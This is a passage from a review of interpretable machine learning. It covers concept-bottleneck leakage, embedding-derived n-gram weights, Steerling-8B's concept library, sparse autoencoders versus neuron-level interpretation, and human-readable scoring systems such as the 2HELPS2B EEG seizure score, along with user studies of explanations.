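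*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga also co-wrote, weakens the case for benign leakage on its own terms. It proves that correcting a concept can do any amount of harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds to within any chosen margin. The harm depends on how the final step combines the features, whereas both conditions describe only what the features contain.

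The cuckoo's bill can illustrate the problem. Suppose the "yellow bill" score is the true colour y plus an error g from glare, and an unlabelled feature measures the glare:

(y + g) − g = y

The final layer has learned to subtract the glare, so the errors cancel. If a birdwatcher correctly changes the bill score to y but leaves the unlabelled feature unchanged, the final layer still subtracts the glare, and the result, y − g, is worse than the original answer.

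Correcting every concept is also unrealistic when a model has dozens or hundreds of them. Verghese and colleagues therefore trained hybrid models on 80 sets of 50 CUB concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, the models did slightly better on average once every concept was correct. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model at some point did worse than with no corrections. A new penalty on corrections that increase the error reduced this to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy.

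The percentages overstate the harm because they count any increase in error, however small. With the first training term alone, the largest increase averaged 0.0054. For comparison, models without either term ended up 0.0198 worse after every correction. The new penalty reduced the average largest increase to 0.0004. Still, a doctor who corrects three findings in an x-ray model could not tell whether the third correction had helped.

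Marcou and colleagues try to solve the problem by also updating the unlabelled features. Their model learns how these features vary with the named concepts, and when a person corrects a concept, it adjusts the features that usually change with it. In the cuckoo example, correcting the bill colour could also reduce the glare feature, so the final layer would subtract less. But the birdwatcher could not check whether the changes to the unlabelled features were right.

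## Learned concepts in text classifiers and language models

A text classifier can benefit from a language model and still use words as its primitives, because the language model can help choose the weights without being used to make predictions. Image classifiers cannot do the same with pixels, which have no useful names. Other text methods replace words with features that a network computes for each text. These features raise the same doubts as the concepts and prototypes in image models.

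### N-gram weights from embeddings

Aug-Linear, which *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (2022) introduced under the name Aug-GAM, produces an ordinary n-gram model with unusual weights. Fitting it takes four steps:

1. Split each training text into n-grams made of whole words, so that no feature is a fragment.
2. Run each n-gram through a language model by itself to get its embedding, φ.
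3. Add up the embeddings of all the n-grams in the text.
4. Fit a linear model with weights w to these sums.

The language model itself doesn't change. The score of a text with n-grams x₁, x₂ and so on is then

β + w·(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + …) = β + w·φ(x₁) + w·φ(x₂) + …

where β is a constant and the dot stands for a weighted sum. Each term on the right depends on only one n-gram, so a program can calculate it once and store it in a dictionary. After that, a prediction only requires looking up numbers and adding them. If the language model had read the whole text at once, it would have mixed the words together, and the score would not split up this way.

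Suppose that embeddings have just two numbers and that w = (1, −0.5):

| N-gram | Embedding | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | (2, 0) | 2 |
| marvellous | (1.9, 0.2) | 1.8 |
| dull | (−1, 1) | −1.5 |

"Marvellous" gets a sensible weight even if it never occurs in the training reviews, because its embedding is close to that of "wonderful". This should help most with rare phrases such as "wonderful ending", whose naive Bayes weight came from a single review. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, still far fewer than nine million separate weights. FastText also made n-grams share weights, but it grouped them without regard to meaning.

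The finished model has the usual limits of n-gram models, such as a very long list of overlapping features and trouble with distant negation. Unlike with naive Bayes, a reader also can't check where a weight came from. The naive Bayes weight of 2 for "wonderful" came from counts of reviews that anyone could repeat, whereas the weight of 1.8 for "marvellous" comes from an embedding that nobody can read. This probably matters little to someone who only wants to know how the model reached a score, but more to someone who has to justify the weights.

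### Answers to yes-or-no questions

*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses features that people can read. Each feature is a language model's answer to a yes-or-no question about the text, and training consists of choosing the questions. A classifier then computes a weighted sum of the answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

They used the method to predict brain activity. A scanner measured the response of each brain voxel while people took in language, and a linear model predicted that response from the answers. The method did significantly better than an established readable baseline and needed very few questions. A scientist can see from the weights, for example, that a voxel responds more when the text mentions a place.

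Questions can also capture things that n-grams miss. "I loved every minute of it, especially the closing credits" has no negative words, but a language model can answer yes to "Is the reviewer being sarcastic?" The question names the feature, and a person can check its value by reading the review and answering the same question, which isn't possible with a number in an embedding.

However, this method needs the opaque language model for every prediction, whereas Aug-Linear needs it only while someone is building the dictionary. Asking fifty questions about each of 10,000 documents requires 500,000 answers. Benara and colleagues found that a model that needs less computation can approximate the answers well, which solves the problem of producing so many. But a model that learns to imitate the answers may rely on features that tend to occur with them, much as the bird encoders inferred belly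 colour from the species.

The choice of questions also determines how much a reader learns from the final layer. A builder could use "Is this review positive?" as the only question. The model would be short, readable and probably very accurate, but its one weight would explain nothing, because the language model would already have classified the review by answering the question. The weights are informative only if the questions differ enough from the classification task itself.

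Concept bottlenecks for text have the same difficulty. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Sun and colleagues that used ChatGPT to define concepts for three text classification datasets. For AG News, the categories included world, sport, business and technology news, which are also the topics the classifier has to choose between. A concept that close to a topic can help the classifier choose correctly without doing much to explain the choice. Madsen and colleagues object instead that such lists are far too narrow for a model that has to write about everything.

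### How Steerling-8B got its concepts

Guide Labs, an AI company, built Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters and a concept bottleneck just before its output. It is a diffusion language model, which means that it generates text by filling in masked tokens, not strictly from left to right. Steerling-8B does this in blocks of 64 tokens.

A general language model needs a very large list of concepts, and no suitable one existed, so Madsen and colleagues built their own with a pipeline called Atlas:

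1. **Tagging.** They took 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, and cut them into 44 million short chunks. A language model gave each chunk about 10 to 15 free-form tags. A chunk about a Pokémon game, for instance, got "gaming", "shiny-mechanics" and "how-to". After they removed duplicates, 14 million different tags remained.
2. **Grouping.** They sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters with k-means, the procedure that Coates and colleagues used on image patches. "Missing pet" and "missing dog" should end up in the same cluster. A language model scored how well each cluster hung together, and they discarded about 17,000 clusters that scored poorly.
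3. **Naming.** The language model gave each remaining cluster a short label and a one-sentence description.
4. **Merging.** They combined clusters with nearly the same meaning, which left about 33,600 concepts. With short lists for tone, references to demographic groups and matters of AI alignment, the library has 33,732.

They then trained a smaller model to recognise the concepts and used it to label the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks. People did not write any of these labels, and they are fairly loose. A language model rated how strongly each predicted concept was present in held-out chunks on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.94, where 3 means "moderately present". Human ratings at earlier stages of the pipeline were about 0.4 points higher than the language model's, so the true average may be slightly higher.

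The library also reflects its sources. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, and analysis, geometry and algebra alone account for more than 3,700. Lawyers or doctors would probably want different concepts.

### What people made of the library

A language model can invent a fluent name for almost any group of tags, so Madsen and colleagues tested whether people would recognise the concepts. They showed people the words most typical of each concept, using a measure called lift:

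lift = (the word's frequency in chunks with the concept) ÷ (its frequency in all chunks)

If "referee" makes up 0.2% of the words in chunks about football and 0.01% of the words overall, its lift is 20.

In the first part of the study, nine people saw the word lists for 100 concepts without their labels. They suggested a name for each list and rated how clearly the words formed a single concept. In 55% of the 303 responses, people found a recognisable concept. They rated 27% as borderline and 17% as incoherent or noisy.

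In the second part, eight people rated how well various names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from:

| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas, for this concept | 3.98 |
| A person, for this concept | 3.50 |
| Atlas, for a concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| Atlas, for a nearby concept in a library catalogue | 2.08 |

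Atlas's names scored higher than the human ones, and the low scores for the wrong names suggest that raters weren't just approving anything plausible. The comparison didn't favour Atlas either, since the human namers worked from the same word lists that the raters saw, while Atlas used tags. But some concepts were technical, and the people naming them may not have known the field.

Madsen and colleagues say the study validates Atlas's naming method, not every concept in the library. The study also tests the library rather than Steerling-8B, so a good name for a list of football words doesn't establish that the number the model computes under that name responds to football. To check this, they asked a language model to compare each concept's name with the output tokens the concept favours most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means the tokens partly represent the concept and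 4 means they mostly do.

### An exact sum for every token

An ordinary language model's last layer produces a vector h, called the hidden state. To score a possible token y, the model multiplies h by a vector for that token, W(y), and adds up the products. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = named + unnamed + residual

The named part is a weighted sum, k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …, where kᵢ runs from 0 to 1 and expresses how strongly concept i is present, and Kᵢ is a vector that the model has learned for that concept. The unnamed part has the same form, but its 101,196 concepts come from training alone, without labels. The residual is whatever is left. Multiplying each part by W(y) gives

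score of y = named·W(y) + unnamed·W(y) + residual·W(y)

With invented numbers, the score of the token "goal" might break down like this:

| Part | Contribution |
|---|---|
| "Football matches", 0.9 × 2 | 1.8 |
| "Tax law", 0.2 × −1 | −0.2 |
| All unnamed concepts | 5.4 |
| Residual | 1.0 |
| Total | 8.0 |

The final version uses at most 32 named concepts, 128 unnamed concepts and a residual for each token, so a reader has a limited number of concepts to examine. The concepts are features of the hidden state rather than the input tokens, so the model can apply one to a whole phrase after joining the pieces of a word.

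The three parts add up exactly to h because the residual is defined as the difference between h and the other two. They would do so even if every concept were meaningless. Madsen and colleagues point out that if the residual accounted for most of h, the breakdown would be exact but practically empty. The breakdown's usefulness depends on how large the parts are and whether the names are right.

The training addresses this in several ways. One penalty compares the named concepts with the chunk labels, another trains the unnamed concepts to supply whatever the correct named concepts leave out, and a third discourages the two groups from carrying the same information. The training also drops the residual at random to limit the model's reliance on it. A label shows only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, which for web text is about 150 tokens long, so for most of training the model has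 to infer which tokens the concept belongs to.

### How much of the score has a name

Madsen and colleagues measure the size of the parts with a figure they call concept contribution:

(|named| + |unnamed|) ÷ (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

The bars mean that minus signs are ignored. For "goal", the result is (1.6 + 5.4) ÷ 8.0 = 0.875. The average for Steerling-8B is 0.876, or 0.893 after further training to follow instructions.

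The 88% figure counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones, so it doesn't measure how much of each prediction comes from concepts that people understand. In the example, named concepts contribute only 1.6 of the 8 points, or 20%. If the named and unnamed parts swapped sizes, the named share would be 67.5%, but the concept contribution would still be 0.875. None of the paper's four interpretability measures gives the named share separately, although it is the number a reader would most want to know. Because training pushes the unnamed concepts to fill the gap, we would expect a high total whatever the named share is.

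The concept contribution also ignores signs, so it can be high even when the concepts cancel out. Suppose the named part contributes 4, the unnamed part −4 and the residual 1. The concept contribution is 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89, even though the whole score comes from the residual. There is no evidence that this happens often, but an average of sizes can't rule it out.

The residual is small on average but not negligible. Madsen and colleagues decided to keep it after testing a smaller model without it. Removing the residual automatically raises the concept contribution to 1, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible way to continue a passage, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the same model with a residual.

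The names could be wrong even if the named share is high. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender, the same kind of leakage found in image models. Their penalty against overlap doesn't address this directly, because it compares the named concepts as a group with the unnamed ones. It also detects only linear relationships. The measured overlap nearly doubled during instruction training, from 1.55 to 2.86.

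A more direct way to test whether a concept's name is accurate is to strengthen the concept and see what the model writes. Madsen and colleagues did this for 72 random concepts, adding each concept's vector to the hidden state while the model generated text. A language model then rated how strongly the text expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. The average was 1.07, compared with 0.03 without any intervention and 0.91 when they described the concept in the prompt instead. Many of the vectors evidently have roughly the effect you'd expect from their names. But adding them also made the text less fluent, and about a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the researchers added their vectors.

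They attributed this to the absence of such interventions in training, and added a short phase to train the model to respond to them. The score rose to 1.25. The added phase makes the model easier to control, but the higher score is weaker evidence about the names, because the model was trained to produce each concept's typical words on demand.

Even if every concept had a perfect name, the sum would cover only the model's last step. The concept module has about 4% of the model's parameters. Most of the rest belong to the network that processes the text and computes h, and nobody can read how that network arrives at 0.9 for "football matches". Madsen and colleagues write, "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable." They promise answers to particular questions about an output, such as which concepts contributed to its score. In that respect Steerling-8B resembles the concept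 models for birds, though it has a far longer list of concepts and a large unnamed part beside that list.

### Features found after training

Steerling-8B's concepts were named before the model learned features for them. A sparse autoencoder instead extracts features from an already trained model, and the features are named afterward. The method became popular because single neurons, the obvious units, seemed unsuitable. Anthropic (2023) argued that a neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, since many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

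A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal vector as

h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + error

where each d is a fixed direction and only a few of the a values are above zero for any one input. Training makes the error small while keeping the number of active features low. A person or a language model then looks at the texts that activate each feature and suggests a name. Researchers have found some striking features in this way, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

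This formula has the same form as Steerling-8B's sum and is just as exact when the error term is included, but the training objectives differ. Madsen and colleagues object that an autoencoder is trained only to reproduce the vector, so a feature can help with that without being a unit the model computes with. They also note that autoencoders with different random starting points find different features, which makes it hard to regard any one set as the model's own primitives.

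In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues tested how much the learned features matter by leaving part of the autoencoder at its random starting values and training only the rest. In one version, the directions d could move only slightly from where they began. When the researchers replaced a language model's internal activity with this autoencoder's version of it, the model's predictions changed about as little as with a fully trained autoencoder, and sometimes less. They also measured how well the five features that best indicated some property of a text could together predict that property. The versions with frozen random parts did only 3% to 8% worse than fully trained ones.

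The result is similar to Thiry and colleagues' with an image classifier built on patches of random noise. Given enough random features, some will be related to almost anything, and a simple classifier can find them. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that the features are meaningful.

This doesn't prove that the features mean nothing. Defenders of sparse autoencoders can fairly reply that the baselines were partly trained and still did slightly worse, and that an average over many features can hide a minority that are both real and useful. A feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in every language, and to nothing else, would be hard to dismiss as luck. The problem lies as much in the tests as in the features, and anyone who wants to use a feature as a primitive has to check it individually.

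### The return to single neurons

Several groups argued in 2026 that researchers had given up too early on the neurons in a language model's feed-forward networks. Each neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation, a single number, and adds the result to the model's running total, so its contribution has the same form as that of a concept in Steerling-8B. Neurons also have the advantage over autoencoder features of being undeniably part of the model's own calculation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a computation takes no more neurons than autoencoder features.

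Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, makes the boldest version of the argument in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata contends that researchers misread the early evidence. In this account, the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share, and the last layer of Inception v1 looked hopeless mainly because the network's design was flawed and the tools for studying it were weak. According to the essay, with later design improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

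In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons in each layer of a language model for each token, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. They also report that a short description of a neuron can predict when it will fire. Not every neuron is simple. For example, one responds mostly to Colorado but in rare cases to tornadoes.

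In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working with Anthropic, look at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron fires for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Those inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

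That is good news for anyone who wants to name neurons, but it only covers concepts that a neuron adds "at once." A neuron that adds one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others would pass this test and still be unstable, because no single name would fit every case. Cammarata's estimate is closer to what stability requires, but even by that estimate one in ten neurons would not qualify.

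*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether individual neurons are informative on their own. Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by their descriptions and effects, without training anything, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. A single neuron can therefore be a reasonable primitive for some tasks, and it comes with a testable name.

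Critics have mostly questioned how far this goes towards understanding a whole model. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. *Media Monitor* also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, is more sympathetic but notes that nobody outside the leading companies can check whether the results apply to models with unpublished designs.

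The most concrete criticism concerns the number of neurons a model needs. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Even the 320 neurons per layer in Tigges and colleagues' test would add up to 12,800 for a single token in a model with 40 layers, which is too many for a person to read, however clear each one was.

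Defenders of neurons have a partial answer. Shone and Dunlap accept that facts are spread over many neurons, and that many must usually be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. But they find that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a reader who looks at a few of them would not be badly misled. Cammarata expects software agents to do most of the reading, by running very large-scale experiments to test explanations of neurons and their connections. That might well produce a reliable account of a language model, but the model would still not be transparent in the way a points table is, because people would be reading the agents' account of the calculation and not the calculation itself.

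## Scoring systems in use, and studies with people

A transparent model can work on a raw signal if a person first writes down what the signal shows. Doctors do this with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. With 20 electrodes, each read 200 times a second, one hour of EEG is about 14 million numbers. A single voltage is as uninformative as a single pixel, but a trained reader can recognise patterns in the traces, and these can go into a points table.

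### Points for seizure risk

Critically ill patients often have seizures with no outward signs, which only an EEG can detect. Long recordings are expensive, so hospitals need to know which patients to keep monitoring. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, used 5,427 recordings from three hospitals to build a score for this, called 2HELPS2B:

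| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief runs of rhythmic discharges that may be very short seizures (BIRDs) | 2 |
| Discharges that repeat regularly on one side of the brain, or independently on both, or rhythmic slow waves on one side | 1 |
| "Plus" features, meaning extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of one of those patterns | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second (slow waves across the whole brain don't count) | 1 |
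| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| A seizure in the past, or a recent event that looked like one | 1 |

The researchers started with 24 candidate variables and used a fitting method that allowed at most six items and only whole-number points. A conventional model they fitted under the same limits ranked patients by risk equally well, but its risk estimates were typically wrong by 8.9 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for 2HELPS2B.

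The published risk for each total fits a short formula:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − total))

Each extra point multiplies the odds of a seizure by e, or about 2.7, and a total of 3 means even odds.

Suppose a patient with bleeding in the brain has had an episode of twitching in the right arm. The first hour of EEG shows discharges on the left side that repeat about once a second, and nothing else on the list. The twitching counts as a suspected seizure and adds 1 point, and the discharges add another. A total of 2 means a risk of 27%. If the discharges later speed up to 2.5 per second, the total rises to 3 and the risk to 50%.

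Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk*, tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six hospitals:

| Total | Predicted risk | Had seizures, original patients | Had seizures, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
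| 5 | 88% | 84% | 93% (5 or more) |

The typical error in the new patients was 4.0 percentage points. The AUC, which measures how well a score ranks patients, was 0.804, almost the same as the original 0.819. The score also worked when the researchers calculated it from the first hour of EEG alone. They recommend stopping the recording after that hour if the total is 0, continuing to 12 hours if it is 1, and to at least 24 hours if it is higher. Later papers, such as *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness*, apply the score to other questions.

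Most of the items are informative on their own. In the first study, 69% of the recordings with BIRDs also contained a seizure, compared with about one in eight recordings overall. "Plus" features are an exception. In the 2020 version, they count only when the patient also has a pattern that already earns a point, so a patient with them always scores at least 2.

The 2020 study took its EEG findings from the hospitals' own reports and treated any finding the reports left out as absent. Its results therefore include the effects of ordinary reading mistakes, which makes the small error more impressive. The study didn't test whether a second reader would have given the same patient the same score.

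### How often EEG readers agree

Jing, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns*, asked 30 experts to sort ten-second pieces of EEG into six classes: seizures, four repeating patterns and "other". Two of the four patterns earn a point in 2HELPS2B. On average, two experts chose the same class 52% of the time. Corrected for chance, so that random guessing scores 0% and perfect agreement scores 100%, their agreement was 42%. Experts agreed with the majority's choice 65% of the time.

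Most of the disagreement came from different thresholds. The experts seem to have detected much the same signs, but they differed on how clear a pattern had to be before they would name it. This is less serious than meaning different things by the same term, but it can still change a score. A strict reader might not count the discharges in the patient with the twitching arm, which would make the total 1, the risk 12% and the recommended recording 12 hours long instead of 24.

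BIRDs, the item worth the most points in 2HELPS2B, may also be one of the hardest to recognise. *Inter-Rater Reliability of EEG-Based Encephalopathy Grading* tested experts on a different EEG scale and found that they detected only 57% of BIRDs. Some mistook BIRDs for isolated discharges, which would earn 1 point in 2HELPS2B instead of 2.

Ten-second pieces are probably a harder test than the score itself, which asks only whether a pattern occurs at some point in a much longer recording. Studies of longer recordings have had mixed results:

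- *Automated Long-Term EEG Review* compared four reviewers with a reference reading of six-hour recordings. Their agreement on repeating patterns ranged from 0.45 to 0.72 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect. But they spent only about three minutes on each recording.
- In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, five reviewers agreed on 70.5% of the labels for whole recordings. About 81% of the recordings in the study contained nothing epileptic, which makes agreement easier.
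- Beuchat, Alloussi and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective evaluation of interrater agreement between EEG technologists and neurophysiologists*, report 97% agreement on seizures, including prolonged ones, in 1,528 recordings of 20 minutes.

The EEG reader does the job of the encoder in a two-stage image model. Nobody can read a neurologist's visual system either, but a neurologist works from published definitions and can show which part of the trace earned a point. A colleague who disagrees about one item can change it and recalculate the score. This depends on people knowing the terms. A patient's family would probably understand "lateralized periodic discharges" no better than x₃, and Struck and colleagues encourage hospitals that adopt the score to use a public training course.

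### Clouds over ice

Experts can also write primitives as formulas, so that nobody has to look at each picture. Climate researchers need to know how much of the Arctic is under cloud, but in satellite pictures clouds look very much like snow and ice. MISR, an instrument on a NASA satellite, has nine cameras that photograph the same ground from different angles. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2008), in *Daytime Arctic cloud detection based on multi-angle satellite data with case studies*, calculate three features from these pictures for each pixel, which covers about a kilometre of ground:

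- The first is the correlation between views from different angles. Software lines up the pictures so that each point on the ground has the same position in all of them. Clear ground then looks similar in every view. A cloud is above the ground, so it covers a different place in each view, and the correlation falls.
- The second is the change in brightness with angle. Very low clouds hardly shift between views, so correlation can miss them, but clouds scatter more sunlight forward than ice does. If F is the brightness in a camera that catches this light and D is the brightness from straight above, the feature is (F − D) ÷ (F + D). With invented readings of 51 and 49, ice would score 0.02, and a cloud with readings of 65 and 35 would score 0.3.
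- The third is the variation in brightness among neighbouring pixels. Smooth ice has so little detail that the correlation between views is mostly camera noise. Very low variation identifies this kind of ice.

The classifier is a single rule with three thresholds. It labels a pixel clear if the variation is very low, or if the correlation is high and the change in brightness is low. Otherwise it labels the pixel cloudy.

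The rule agreed with expert labels about 92% of the time. Shi, Clothiaux and colleagues (2007), in *Detection of daytime arctic clouds using MISR and MODIS data*, report similar accuracy for the standard cloud map from another instrument on the same satellite. The map was right for 90.7% of the labelled pixels in partly cloudy scenes and 93.4% in scenes that were completely clear or overcast. The experts had labelled 5.1 million of the 7.1 million usable pixels. They probably left out the most ambiguous ones, in which case both methods would do worse on the full images.

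These features can be named and are stable, and a physicist can explain why each one bears on the answer. They also compare neighbouring pixels and different views, which a weighted sum of single pixels cannot do. But they depend on knowing the cameras' angles, on software that can line up the ground without first recognising what is in the picture, and on clouds differing from ice in their height and in how they scatter light. An ordinary photograph shows a scene from only one angle, and no comparable physical measurement distinguishes a cat from a dog. Experts would have to look for new features for each new question, and for most objects they might not find any. Even for clouds, some researchers now let a network learn the features, as Mosadegh and Nolin did in *Cloud Detection over Sea Ice Using a Neural Network*.

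### Rewriting the columns of the child-welfare model

Many of the 400 or more columns in the child-welfare model that Zytek and colleagues studied confused the screeners who used it, even though none were raw signals. The researchers retrained the model with only the features that met their definitions of interpretability. In a news article by Zewe (2022), *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models*, Zytek says that "the performance decrease was almost negligible".

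Zytek doesn't give a figure, so this is an expert's report rather than a measurement others can check. The result is still quite plausible, because some of the changes that Zytek and colleagues recommend lose no information. "The child has no siblings" means the same as "the child has siblings: FALSE", but screeners preferred the first. Other changes lose a little information, such as replacing exact ages with "infant", "toddler" and "teenager", or adding up separate counts of referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse. Dropping a column can also lose little information when hundreds of others overlap with it.

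The retraining doesn't show whether screeners understood the new model better or made better decisions with it. It also can't produce a general list of good features, because different users want different things. Zewe reports that intensive-care doctors preferred the actual pulse readings to a summary of them, while education researchers preferred a summary called "participation" to a count of forum posts.

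### A network in place of the EEG reader

If trained readers are scarce, a network could find the EEG patterns instead. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) presents a prototype network that uses the same six classes as Jing and colleagues. The network encodes 50 seconds of EEG as 1,275 numbers and compares them with 45 stored examples. Each class has five examples, and the other 15 are borderline cases, one for each pair of classes.

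As in ProtoPNet, the final layer is a weighted sum of similarity scores. Here the scores range from 0 for unrelated recordings to 64 for a perfect match. At the start of training, a seizure example, for instance, has a weight of 1 for seizure and −1 for every other class. The user can see the closest examples and how much each one adds to the sum.

Eight medical workers, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, tested the system. None was an EEG expert. Each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the system's help and once without. Their average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it, and all eight were more accurate with help.

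Practice explains little of the improvement with help. The three people who had help first, and so had less practice when they used it, still did 20 points better with it. The five who worked without help first did 27 points better with it, though they might have improved by the second round anyway.

The test cannot show that the examples caused the improvement. The screen displayed a matching EEG beside a bar chart of the network's predictions, and no group saw the bar chart alone. Someone who ignored the matching EEG and always chose the tallest bar might have improved just as much. One user wrote that it was "useful to have the probabilities", and another that the system was worst at finding comparable EEGs. Users also agreed with one another more often with help (62% of the time) than without it (47%). They may have learned to recognise the patterns, or they may only have been following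 the same bars.

The 100 recordings were also clearer than those on a real ward, because the researchers chose ones on which experts largely agreed.

Barnett and colleagues claim "perfect fidelity" for their explanations, because the sum that the user sees is the one the network computes. They also acknowledge that "the interpretability is limited to the final steps of the model". A doctor who sees a similarity score of 50 has to guess whether it reflects the height of the waves, their spacing or something else. The researchers also checked whether recordings that are close together in the network belong to the same class. On average, 71% of a recording's ten nearest neighbours shared its class, compared with 65% in an earlier black-box network. For seizures the figure was only 31%. This is much better than chance, because seizures are rare in the data, but it means that most of the nearest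 neighbours of seizure recordings were not seizures.

The network could also supply some of the items for 2HELPS2B, since it recognises two of the patterns that earn a point. The sum would be as readable as before, but nobody could tell which part of the trace had led the network to identify a pattern.

### Whether explanations help people notice mistakes

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 people each to find out whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. They compared four methods on photographs of birds. GradCAM draws a heatmap to show which areas of a picture influenced an ordinary network's prediction. BagNet's heatmap shows the evidence from each patch, ProtoPNet shows its matching prototypes, and ProtoTree uses prototypes as the questions in a decision tree. The participants were not bird experts, and the researchers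 hid the species names so that people had to use the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible answers and chose the one they thought was right, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The last column covers pictures that the model classified correctly.

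| Method | Right predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Chose the right answer from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. This task measures trust more than understanding, because someone who believed every prediction would judge all the correct ones correctly. Asking people to choose among four options is a better test of whether an explanation helps. People did better than chance with all four methods, but the explanations helped less when the model was wrong, with success falling to 26.4% for GradCAM and 32.0% for BagNet.

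A poor result on this task doesn't prove that people misunderstood the model, because the explanations for right and wrong answers may look alike. Even someone who understood the model perfectly could not then choose between them. Kim and colleagues therefore also asked people which answer the model itself would give. With BagNet, people only had to pick the heatmap with the strongest colour, since the model adds up the evidence each heatmap shows. They chose correctly 50.4% of the time on pictures the model got right. Although BagNet's sum is exact, people evidently found it hard to judge by eye.

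*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises how HIVE tests prototype models. HIVE groups the prototypes by class and hides the similarity scores, so participants don't follow the model's steps. It also asks for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, and people rate these inconsistently. The first criticism is fair, so the results for ProtoPNet apply to a simplified version of its explanations. However, a full explanation has ten prototypes for each species, with heatmaps, scores and weights, and Kim and colleagues simplified it after pilot studies. The second criticism matters less for the task of choosing among four options, which needs no ratings.

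Concept explanations can also overwhelm people. Ramaswamy and colleagues studied them using HIVE's approach and concluded that explanations become much less useful with more than 32 concepts. The usual concept bottleneck for classifying birds has 112. Steerling-8B stays within the 32-concept limit for named concepts, but the study of its labels didn't test whether the concepts helped people predict or check what the model did.

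Participants still valued explanations. On average, before switching to a model without explanations, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk setting and 10.9 points more accurate in a high-risk one. These figures measure people's preferences, but not whether the explanations they saw were worth that much accuracy.

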